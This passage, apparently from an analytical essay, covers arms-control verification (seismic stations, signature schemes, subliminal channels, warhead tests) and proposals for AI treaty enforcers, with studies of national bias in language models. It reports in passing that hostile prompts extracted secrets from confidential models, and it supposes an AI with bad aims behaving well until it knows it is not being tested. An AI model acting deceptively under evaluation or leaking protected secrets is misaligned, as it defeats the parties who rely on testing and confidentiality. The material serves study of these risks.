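Better instruments could partly make up for fewer inspections, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country has 100 sizeable seismic events in a year, one of which is a secret test, and the stations identify 80 of the others as earthquakes. Inspectors who visit three of the remaining 20 sites at random have a 15% chance of reaching the right one. Ten visits would raise the chance to 50%, but so would three visits if better stations left only six events unexplained. The Federation of American Scientists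 noted in March 1963 that Washington might reportedly ask for fewer inspections if the rest of the system were "foolproof".

### Why the offer failed

In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year along with the three stations. The offer was a considerable concession from a government that called inspection espionage. Foreigners could help to deliver and replace the sealed instruments, with Soviet personnel and aircraft involved. Inspectors would have to fly with Soviet crews, behind screened windows and without cameras.

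On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, so their position did not hold up the talks for long. The number of inspections held them up for longer. The United States was asking for eight to ten a year, while Khrushchev thought Dean had signalled that three would be enough. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had asked him in October whether two or three stations and two or three inspections would be acceptable. Dean maintained that he had said no.

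Jacobson and Stein describe another possible source of the confusion. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had privately told a Soviet scientist that Washington could reduce its demand if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three on the understanding that this would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed and thought he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

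The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Western governments wanted to start with the size of the area that inspectors could search, their equipment and how they would choose an event. Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections first, and suspected that the technical questions were a way of delaying the treaty. The treaty of August 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

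The black boxes would have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. The Soviet government was prepared to have a foreign instrument on its territory, but was much less willing to let in the people needed to investigate whatever the instrument's readings left unexplained.

### Authentic data without secrecy

The stations would also have raised a problem that the negotiators barely got to. The country hosting a station has to worry that the box is sending out data on more than ground movements, and the country receiving the data has to worry that the host is feeding it false readings. American listening equipment in UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq later showed that the host's worry was realistic.

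In his letter, Kennedy suggested a partial check for the monitor, in which observers would periodically visit the stations and place portable seismometers on the same pedestals as the sealed ones. Two instruments on one pedestal should record the same movements, so a large difference would suggest a fault or tampering. But this would not protect the readings between visits.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on protecting the data themselves. Encryption would make the readings hard to forge, but no suspicious host government would let a foreign device transmit messages it could not read. Simmons instead proposed proving where a reading came from without keeping it secret.

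In one version, the station sends each reading openly and adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the reading and a secret key kept inside the sealed box. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the secret key. If the host changes even one digit of the reading, the signature no longer matches the reading.

This protects the monitor better than the host. If the monitor made the secret key, it could keep a copy, sign invented readings and accuse the host of a test. The remedy in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) is to link two or more separate authentication channels. In effect, each party contributes its own signing unit, and a reading counts only if every signature is valid. Each party then has to trust only its own unit, and a forger would need every other party's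 help. An outside arbiter could also check the record.

Khrushchev's three-member executive would also have required all its members to agree, and his critics expected paralysis. Simmons's arrangement avoids this because a signing unit has no discretion and signs whatever the sensor records, including readings that embarrass the government that supplied the unit. A government could still sabotage its own unit, but the others would see that the signatures had stopped.

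Simmons assumed that the measuring equipment worked and considered only tampering with the data. An authentic reading can still be misleading if the host has disguised the event. According to Jacobson and Stein, Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that a test in a large underground cavity could greatly exceed ten kilotons and remain below the detection threshold of the system the West was then proposing. The cavity would muffle the shock, so the stations' readings would be accurate but show very little.

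### A message inside the signature

In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union would need messages with signatures that the Americans could not forge. While studying the scheme, Simmons discovered a more troubling weakness, that these signatures could also carry hidden information. He called this a subliminal channel and described it publicly in 1983.

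Such a channel can exist whenever the same message has more than one valid signature. If there are two, a rigged device can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. If there are four, it can send two binary digits at a time. The host finds an accurate reading with a valid signature and has no reason to suspect that the choice of signature carries a hidden message.

Even a very small channel could have ruined the missile scheme. Ten binary digits give 1,024 combinations, enough to number every silo in the field. A device that could hide two digits in each signature would need only five messages to reveal its position. The Soviet Union could then have aimed only at the occupied silos.

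According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons said that the United States dropped the scheme because of its cost, not because of his discovery. He later found the same weakness in the Digital Signature Algorithm, which the US government proposed as a standard in 1991 and which was better suited to hidden messages than any other setting yet discovered. This does not show that its designers intended the weakness, but a government receiving the device could not have known whether it was deliberate, and the danger would have been the same either way.

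Engineers can close the channel by removing the device's choice of signature or by letting the host add random numbers that the designer cannot predict. In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt proposed a practical system that provably left no room for hidden messages, and discussed its use in verifying treaties. The host can check such a proof without trusting the person who wrote it. But the proof covers only the signature, so the host must still make sure that the box contains the proven design and nothing else, such as a radio.

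### Joint design and old hardware

Rival governments can reduce the risk of a rigged device by designing it together. Each can then examine the plans, object to parts it does not understand and test the finished equipment. This works best if the device is simple, because every extra function gives each side's engineers more places to hide something.

In July 1960 the United States proposed an early form of mutual inspection for a joint research programme on detecting underground explosions. The Soviet Union feared that the Americans would use the experimental explosions to develop weapons. Jacobson and Stein report that Washington suggested putting outdated nuclear devices from all three powers into a guarded pool, where each side could examine the inside of the devices before scientists set any off. Tsarapkin called this a step forward but refused to contribute any Soviet devices. The following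 year the United States offered to let Soviet scientists look inside the American devices without asking for similar access in return.

Old devices were useful in 1960 because their secrets mattered less, and old electronics can also be easier to trust. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser describe a measuring device they built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The original manufacturer could hardly have rigged the chip to falsify a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, compared with billions in many modern processors, so an expert can compare its circuits with the published design.

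This is a sensible precaution, but somebody could have altered the chips after they left the factory, or sold convincing modern copies. A government would still need to examine the particular chips it was going to use.

### Random selection

It is hard to examine a device thoroughly without damaging it, and a host will not let an inspector take away a device that has measured a secret weapon. The supplier can partly solve this problem by delivering several identical copies. The other side picks one at random for use, and its experts take the rest apart.

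Suppose the supplier delivers ten copies, the other side chooses one for use, and the experts open the other nine and always recognise rigging. If the supplier rigs one copy, it goes undetected only if the other side happens to choose it, a 1/10 chance. If the supplier rigs two or more, the experts will open at least one of them. A dishonest supplier therefore does best by rigging a single copy, and still has a 90% chance of exposure.

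The method is much weaker if experts can overlook the rigging. The table shows the chance that a rigged copy goes into use undetected, assuming each disassembly gives an independent chance of discovery.

| Copies rigged | Experts always notice | Experts notice half the time | Experts notice one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 39% |

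The supplier should rig as few copies as possible if the experts are good, but all of them if the experts are poor, since any copy they choose will then be rigged. A hidden channel in the signature method would be an extreme case. All ten copies would match the approved plans exactly, so experts who had missed the flaw in the plans would find nothing by taking nine apart.

Random selection therefore protects against a supplier who departs from the agreed design, but not against a trick in the design itself that every reader misses. It also depends on an honest draw and on seals that stop anyone from swapping the chosen copy afterwards.

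### Warhead measurements that reveal only a match

The conflict between host and monitor is especially sharp over warheads. Canadian Pugwash Group's *no cheating* lists gamma-ray and neutron measurements among the ways to verify that a state has dismantled its weapons. But detailed measurements of a real warhead can reveal how it works, so a host will not simply hand over the results.

One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container but displays only a simple answer, such as a green or red light. Scientists from Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working together on a prototype in 2007. The host must believe that the device reveals nothing beyond that answer. The inspector must also believe that the light depends on what is in the container, because a hidden switch could turn it green on command without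 revealing any of the host's secrets.

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding electronics at the critical point. The inspector has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine and wants to know whether another object matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and leaves bubbles in detectors behind it. Before the measurement, the host secretly puts bubbles into the detectors so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector's total to the same agreed number.

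If the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead adds 300 at one detector, the host loads that detector with 700 beforehand. If the second object is also genuine, the inspector counts about 1,000 there and at every other detector, and learns nothing about the warhead's design. If it is a fake that adds 400 bubbles, the inspector counts about 1,100 and can tell that it is a fake.

A dishonest host could try to hide the fake by loading 600 bubbles instead of 700. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the reference warhead and the other to the second object. If the set with 600 ends up behind the reference warhead, it shows only 900 bubbles. The host has a 50% chance of avoiding detection in one round, but only about a 0.1% chance over ten independent rounds.

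The method protects an honest host better than a dishonest one. When the objects match, the inspector sees only the agreed total, but a mismatch can reveal something about how they differ. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in 2016 that the comparison works in a laboratory, using arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

A match proves only that the tested object resembles the reference warhead. If the reference is a fake, all the others can be identical fakes. Inspectors might choose their reference at random from missiles on active duty, because a state that kept fakes there would weaken its own defence. The reliability of the measurement then depends partly on an assumption about how governments behave.

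More recent work has also tried to confirm that weapons are absent, which raises fewer problems because an empty container has no design to protect. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and its partners practised such an inspection at a former missile site in Menzingen, Switzerland, using radiation detectors on closed containers. The participants were cooperative, and no treaty yet relies on the bubble method or the 6502 device. Their designers have good answers to several kinds of cheating, but no hostile government with a real weapon to hide has tried to defeat either system.

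### Measuring and judging

All these devices measure what the parties have agreed to measure, but people still decide whether the result is evidence of a violation and what to do about it. In 1959 American and Soviet experts had the same seismic records and interpreted them along national lines, with the Americans stressing the limits of a monitoring system. Better authentication would not have helped, since neither group claimed that the other had forged the data.

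In August 1962 the Western governments were willing to let neutral inspectors visit sites, but not to let neutral countries help choose them. Their new draft treaty allowed inspection teams made up entirely of people from nonaligned countries. The Burmese delegate then suggested that the international commission, which would include neutral countries, should choose which events to investigate. According to Jacobson and Stein, the West refused because it wanted each nuclear side to choose the events on the other's territory, and was counting on its own intelligence to help it choose.

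The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 divides the work between instruments and people in a similar way. A worldwide network of stations sends data to an international centre, which analyses the data and passes them on. Governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes from a 51-member executive council. The treaty is not in force, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) says that it is not on track to be.

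National governments face the same difficulty with their own evidence. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), State Department officials assess whether other countries are keeping their agreements by comparing each country's actions with its obligations. Often the data or the obligations are unclear, so the officials may find only a "likely violation" or a "highly probable violation". Another government could reasonably choose a different phrase for the same facts. Allan Krass, in a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote of the "essential subjectivity" of verification and said that only negotiation could settle how much verification was enough.

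Measuring still involves some judgement, because someone has to decide how different two objects may be before a green light turns red, or how strong a tremor must be before a station reports it. A stricter threshold catches more cheating but also produces more false accusations against honest governments. Rivals can argue about the threshold openly and write it into a treaty before anyone knows whom it will hurt. They could not have settled in the same way whether Kasavubu or Lumumba was the lawful authority in the Congo, which no instrument could have measured.

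## What an AI enforcer would take over from the official

A language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can read a Security Council resolution, a constitution and diplomatic cables, and offer an opinion on who governs a country. Such a system could conceivably serve as a machine enforcer, judging compliance with an agreement, and perhaps responding to breaches, without a human official deciding each case.

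Enforcing an agreement involves gathering evidence, deciding whether it shows a breach, choosing a response, and carrying it out. In the Congo, Hammarskjöld and his staff did all four under one vague mandate. Under the test-ban treaty of 1963, each government does them for itself. Under current proposals, AI would have a large part in gathering evidence and a small, disputed part in judging it. An AI system that chooses and carries out a response against a state is still speculative.

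### Where current proposals stop

AI is attractive for gathering evidence mainly because inspectors are scarce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance with rules on AI chips, describes physical inspection as the most straightforward method, and one that governments could use now. But inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could help monitor the chip supply chain and review a rival's code without revealing it, if developers can make the systems "competent, trustworthy, and robust to adversaries".

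Other work tries to keep people out of sensitive sites. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes "cooperative technical means" for checking nuclear arsenals after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers sensors attached to AI chips and certificates that show what a computer has run. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

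Most of these proposals leave the judging to people. An article on the Biological Weapons Convention in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes using AI to clean, rank and help interpret the information that governments discuss, but not as "an automated arbiter" of compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each assess compliance for themselves, using information from a technical body. The 1963 arrangement was similar but had no secretariat.

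Demand for a neutral judge may be higher when many states are involved. AMC Insights (2026) found in a dataset of past agreements that the parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral treaties, while 47.4% of multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors. It argues that states find a neutral secretariat's findings harder to dismiss as political, though Guterres's difficulties with Moscow suggest that they can still do so.

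The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* instead proposes that a state's own AI agents, which carry out its instructions, refuse any that would breach a treaty. This would prevent some violations without anyone having to punish them. But other governments would need intrusive monitoring to know that the agents had refused, and an agent might obey the treaty's text while exploiting a loophole in it.

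### A judge that sees both sides' secrets

Access that shows whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in War on the Rocks, argue that this is why arms control is so rare. The information barrier for warheads avoids this problem for one narrow measurement.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for questions in ordinary language. The parties first agree on a model, the exact question, the kinds of data they may submit and the answers the model may give. Each then submits its secrets, and the model releases only a permitted answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO".

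None of their examples involves a treaty. Under an arms treaty, a model could read a laboratory's records and tell the other government only whether they show work on a banned weapon.

The proposal requires that the model keep no memory of a case, that its data follow a fixed path the parties can check, and that the model be both capable and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip built to run one published model. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, shield it from radio signals, and cut its power to wipe its memory.

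An AI judge that keeps no memory of earlier cases cannot hold an old quarrel against anyone, which few diplomats could promise. But it also cannot notice that a state has given the same implausible excuse four times unless the parties show it the earlier cases.

Shumailov and colleagues admit that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model has answered the right question. They also suggest that a party that everyone trusts to be impartial could run the model, though Khrushchev would have doubted that such a party exists.

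One study tested a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a puzzle with an exact answer. The model had to check whether the points of a network were coloured with three colours so that no two linked points matched. It was right 35% of the time across a thousand networks. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. A treaty inspector with this record would refuse to clear most complying states.

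The model was small and is now old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. It did better at writing a program to check the colouring, which is a more lasting result. Where a treaty has exact rules, rivals might do better to have AI write a checking program that both sides can read, and use the model itself only for questions that nobody can reduce to a program.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they believe is the first working version of the idea. They ran three small models inside a part of a chip that outside software cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program it is running and includes a fresh random number chosen by whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

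The researchers also trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets, and added a second model to catch and rewrite answers that revealed too much. In a test with questions about a private document, hostile prompts extracted secrets from two of the three unprotected models every time, and from the third more than half the time. With both protections, the rate fell to between 1% and 3%, including leaks in paraphrase.

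Even a 3% success rate is high between enemies. If each attempt were independent, a government that could ask 100 hostile questions would have a 95% chance of learning at least one secret. Limiting the parties to one agreed yes-or-no question would greatly reduce this risk.

Duddu and He also assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and do not address attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. The Russian or Chinese government would have to accept an American company's signature as proof that the judge was the one it had agreed to.

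### Rivals who arm their compromise

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider an AI system that would perform all four tasks. They suggest that rivals who disagree deeply but are willing to compromise could jointly design AI systems to pursue the compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. This would address what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state refuses a bargain today because its rival may grow stronger and break it. *Law-Following AI 3* gives an example of such a bargain, in which two leading countries agree to stop racing to build advanced AI and to share the economic gains.

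Finnveden and colleagues describe how the judge might work. The institution's founders would spend a long time teaching an AI system how they wanted it to interpret their agreement in difficult cases, then store it unchanged. When a dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the system and give it only the facts it needed. It could also start several copies and present the evidence to them in different orders, to check whether the order affected the verdict. Systems in the field would refer uncertain cases to this central judge. If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution would choose a safe option, even if it was not the best.

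The scheme assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It also assumes that developers can reliably make such systems pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this is achievable with enough time, partly because the judge would not need to be cleverer than a human, but they say nobody has solved the problem yet. They argue that such an institution is feasible and say much less about whether governments would want one.

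Their argument that it would last also requires an enforcer with military and economic power that nobody can challenge. A weaker AI enforcer would be in the position of the UN Force in 1960, which tended to give way to whoever was ready to fight it. But if the members gave an enforcer that much power, they would have created the army that Khrushchev feared, and none of them could take the power back.

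The idea is most plausible for a ban with clear central cases. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction need not treat every borderline case as its founders would have, provided it stops flagrant violations and rarely interferes with anything else. The Congo mandate had no such clear cases after the government split.

### Khrushchev's premises applied to a machine

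Khrushchev's argument started from the fact that one man, the Secretary-General, interpreted and carried out the UN's decisions. An AI enforcer could concentrate this power further, because copies of one model could replace the officials in the field as well as the Secretary-General. This would partly answer Nasser's complaint that most of the people who carried out the Congo mandate favoured the West. But every copy would share the model's flaws, whereas officials such as Bunche and Cordier could make different mistakes.

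Khrushchev denied that any saint existed who could serve all three groups of states. A machine has no nationality, pension or next job, so no government can recall it or promise it an ambassadorship. It would therefore be free of the pressure that Hammarskjöld feared secondment would put on officials. But it would still need funding, and a large contributor could threaten its budget as the United States threatened that of Bustani's organisation. A model might also absorb a bias from its designers or from the text they trained it on, even though it has no country.

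Khrushchev's best argument was that neither bloc could be expected to trust the other's candidate. An AI has an advantage over a human candidate here, because a suspicious government can examine it before appointing it. Moscow could test it on thousands of invented crises, with the West at fault in half of them. Finnveden and colleagues also propose inspecting the system's internal computations to learn why it gave each answer.

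Testers cannot generate every possible input, and a system with bad aims might behave well until it met a situation it knew they could not have faked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a broader objection. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and experts could check the detector against an objective standard. No comparable method exists for finding out in advance whether an AI system will do harm, so examining one is currently much less reliable than checking the detector, though still better than interviewing a diplomat.

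Khrushchev also said that replacing Hammarskjöld would not prevent the same mistakes from happening again. Nobody could test this by replaying September 1960 with a different Secretary-General. With an AI enforcer, investigators can rerun the same case and change one fact at a time. They could give Kasavubu the troops in the provinces and Lumumba the friendly transmitter across the river, disguise the names, and see whether the AI still closed the airports. They could run as many of these reversed cases as they wanted, whereas the real Congo crisis offered very few.

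Taking a majority vote among copies of a model also reduces random errors. If each of nine copies independently has a 20% chance of a wrong verdict, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But the copies are likely to share the model's biases, which a vote would not correct.

None of these advantages supplies a standard of conduct, and Khrushchev denied that the blocs shared one. His objection matters little when a treaty sets a numerical limit, because governments with incompatible ideas of justice can still agree on whether a count of missiles exceeds it. The objection applies almost fully when the AI's instructions are to assist a government but don't specify which one.

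Khrushchev's complaint that the UN still reflected the world of 1945 is stronger against an AI enforcer. If the founders had built one that year to uphold their compromise permanently, the African states that became independent in 1960 would have had no part in its design. Finnveden and colleagues allow for an institution that remains open to approved kinds of change, such as changes made by vote. The members would then have to agree on how to distribute the votes, which was much of what divided them in 1960.

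### The Congo mandate given to a machine

Suppose that in July 1960 the Security Council had given its Congo mandate, and command of the Force, to an AI. When Kasavubu and Lumumba dismissed each other on 5 September, the AI would have had to decide which of them, if either, to treat as the government it was meant to assist. Better intelligence would not have helped, because everyone in Leopoldville with a radio knew what had happened.

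The machine might apply a rule that somebody chose earlier. The table shows four rules that the Council could have written in July.

| Rule written in July | What the machine does on 5 September | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The president may dismiss a prime minister if responsible ministers countersign | Treats Lumumba as dismissed once it has confirmed the signatures | Kasavubu |
| A government remains in office until parliament removes it | Goes on assisting Lumumba | Lumumba |
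| If the government splits, help neither side and leave all facilities open | Lets Lumumba broadcast and fly in his troops | Lumumba |
| If the government splits, help neither side and close the airports and radio station | Does what Cordier did | Kasavubu |

A machine could apply any of these rules impartially, but each would help one of the two men. Khrushchev favoured something like the second rule. According to the United Nations record, he said the troops should have supported the legitimate parliament and government that had requested them. But Kasavubu had joined in that request.

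If the machine had no rule, it might ask for instructions, as Hammarskjöld did over Katanga. Finnveden and colleagues also rely on asking for instructions, but their central judge can always give an answer, while the Council often could not. The airports and the radio station would have to be either open or closed while the machine waited, so it would need a default. The last two rows of the table are the obvious candidates.

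The remaining possibility is that the machine uses its own judgment. A model that prioritized legality might follow its reading of the Congolese constitution. One that prioritized saving lives might ground Lumumba's troops because of the killings in Kasai, and one that prioritized ending colonial rule might keep him in office. All three decisions are defensible, and the machine's choice would depend on how its designer had trained it.

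Running several copies of the AI would still be useful. If six of ten supported Kasavubu and four supported Lumumba, the Council would have good evidence that its mandate had not settled the question, which an official under pressure might not want to admit. If all ten agreed, that would show that their training had settled the question, but the Council still might not have.

The AI enforcer would also depend on whoever described the situation to it. Finnveden and colleagues note that different summaries of a complex case can lead to different judgments. On 5 September the summary would probably have come from Cordier's office, and a report that began with the Kasai killings might have led to a different decision than one that began with Belgian officers in Katanga.

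### Choosing the rule in July

Rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows whom they will help. Suppose Moscow and Washington each value a victory for the man they prefer at 10 points and the prevention of a civil war at 4. A proposed rule would prevent the war by grounding both factions' troops. In July neither government knows which man the rule would favour, so each expects an even chance of victory with or without it. The rule is then worth 9 points to each government and having no rule is worth 5, so both should accept it.

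By September, Moscow and Washington both know that closing the airports will help Kasavubu. The rule is now worth 4 points to Moscow, and having no rule is worth 10. For Washington the figures are 14 and 0, so the two can no longer agree on the rule, even though it has not changed.

A rule set in advance can also bind a human official, as Hammarskjöld's rules for the Force did. If nobody can alter a machine afterwards, it can make the commitment firmer. The parties can also test it on invented crises beforehand to find out what it will do in a real one.

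The more thoroughly each government tests the machine, the better it can predict whom the machine's decisions will favour, and the less likely it is to accept a rule simply because the rule is sensible. Moscow expected to be in the minority at the UN, so it might have assumed from the start that most rules would work against it.

The Council might also have failed to agree if its instructions had to be precise. If its members had needed to specify in July what the Force should do if the president and prime minister fell out, the Congo might have waited weeks for troops. If they had left that decision to the AI's designer, the designer would have had the same discretion that Khrushchev objected to Hammarskjöld having.

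Even a carefully drafted rule would soon have stopped applying. All four rules in the table deal with a quarrel between the president and the prime minister. In mid-September Mobutu pushed both of them aside, and the AI would again have had to determine who the government of the Congo was.

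## Whether AI models share their makers' partiality

An AI enforcer's training would determine how it settled whatever a treaty left open, so Moscow would want to know whether an American-made model favours the United States. Testers can look for this bias with a swap test, in which they run each case twice, swapping the parties' names the second time and changing nothing else, and check that the same conduct gets the same verdict.

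### What a swap test can prove

Suppose testers give an AI model 1,000 case files, each describing a possible breach of an arms treaty. The model finds a breach in 30% of the files when the accused state is Russia, and in 24% when the same files name the United States instead. The conduct is identical, so it cannot explain the 60 extra findings against Russia.

Chance is an unlikely explanation too. Verdicts can vary from run to run, but at most 540 files could have produced different verdicts in the two runs (300 with a finding only against Russia and 240 with one only against the United States). Even then, a model that treated the names alike would produce a gap of 60 or more only about once in a hundred tests. This assumes that the files are independent, and the evidence would be much weaker if they were a thousand variations on a dozen stories.

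The gap would show that the name affected the verdict, but not which verdicts were wrong or whether anyone intended the effect. The model might be too harsh on Russia, too lenient on the United States, or both. A name can also carry relevant information. If one state has lied about its laboratories before, a careful judge might trust its latest explanation less. The parties would have to decide beforehand whether past conduct counts.

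A result with no gap between countries is easy to overrate, because a model can show no gap and still judge badly. A model that never finds a breach would show none. Neither would one that was too harsh on Russia in naval cases and equally harsh on the United States in missile cases, if the testers compared only the totals. Testers need to compare the verdicts file by file and include some cases whose answers they already know.

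### Models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically prominent people in the six official languages of the UN. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. Because they didn't ask the models for their own opinions, the descriptions resemble what an ordinary user would get.

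The answers differed by the model's region of origin. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the maker and the language, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they looked at each separately. American models also differed from one another over progressive values, so a maker's nationality does not explain every difference. Describing a politician favourably is also quite different from ruling on a treaty breach.

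In September 2025, the US government agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The finding is plausible, but the evaluator was a party to the rivalry. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, introduced the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The key findings include no matching count of misleading American narratives. A Chinese diplomat could accept every figure and still object that the test measured only one side's partiality.

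### Disputes between states

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) examines how four models judge 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, the researchers wrote a neutral description and a statement of each side's view, then asked the models which view was correct. The models could also answer that both views were equally correct or that both were wrong.

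On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and the Chinese view 19%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chose the American view 31% of the time and the Chinese view 21%, and most often rated the two equally correct. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American view over the Soviet one 64% of the time. These last two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply takes its own country's side.

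The experiment has no set of correct answers to compare the models' answers with, and one side may have been right more often in the chosen events. The researchers also used only 14 American–Chinese events, which they put to each model three times, and the models are now old.

Salnikov and colleagues also tried swapping the country labels on the two views. Qwen2.5 then rejected both views of American–Chinese events 67% of the time, up from about 10%. The researchers suggest that the swap may have confused the models. Because it attributed each country's actual position to the other, accurate information about the history was a good reason to reject both views. Swap tests therefore work better on invented cases, which have no historical record to contradict.

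Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used invented cases on a much larger scale in *Poli-Bias*, writing 61 scenarios with help from researchers in international law. In one, a country's forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians of the other country die. The team ran each case for pairs of countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, then swapped the two countries' roles. For comparison, they also used pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and pairs of fictional countries. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

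The study used 5,600 pairs of prompts to test seven models from the United States, Europe and China. All seven are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven models were less even-handed with rival countries than with the comparison pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

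The researchers also reworded the first line of some prompts without changing the countries, which should not have affected the answers. For the rival countries, rewording produced an average score of 2.5, while swapping the names produced 3.8. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency, and an auditor who skipped this step would have overstated the effect of the names roughly threefold.

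Much of the remaining difference was in how the answers worded events and assigned responsibility. When the models rated severity from 1 to 10, the two ratings differed by an average of 0.37 points for rival countries and 0.22 for the others. These small gaps are reassuring about an enforcer that issues only a verdict, although a small shift could still decide a borderline case.

The makers' nationality alone also does not explain which countries the answers favoured. Excluding ties, the answers favoured the United States over China in 154 pairs and the reverse in 48, although three of the seven models were Chinese. They favoured Ukraine over Russia in 176 pairs and Russia over Ukraine in 28.

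But some of this may have come from the scoring. In a smaller sample, Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from Claude. The share of pairs favouring the United States over China then fell from 79% to 54%, whereas the share favouring Ukraine over Russia fell only from 82% to 72%. Hiding the names may have removed a prejudice of Claude's or some legitimate background knowledge, and it is unclear from the experiment which. A government that distrusts American models would also have reason to distrust an American model's audit of them.

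### The language of the question

An enforcer serving several states would receive evidence in several languages, and the choice of language can change a model's answers. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes a test that asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When the model Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia viewed the international order, its answer soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party.

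The table shows how often material about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Claude scored these answers too, and the experimenter asked each question only once in each language. He also accessed the models through an outside service whose providers may add their own instructions.

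NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots answered more than 100 prompts almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The disagreement might come from differences between the products or in how strictly the testers scored them.

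In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but country of origin made a bigger difference than language.

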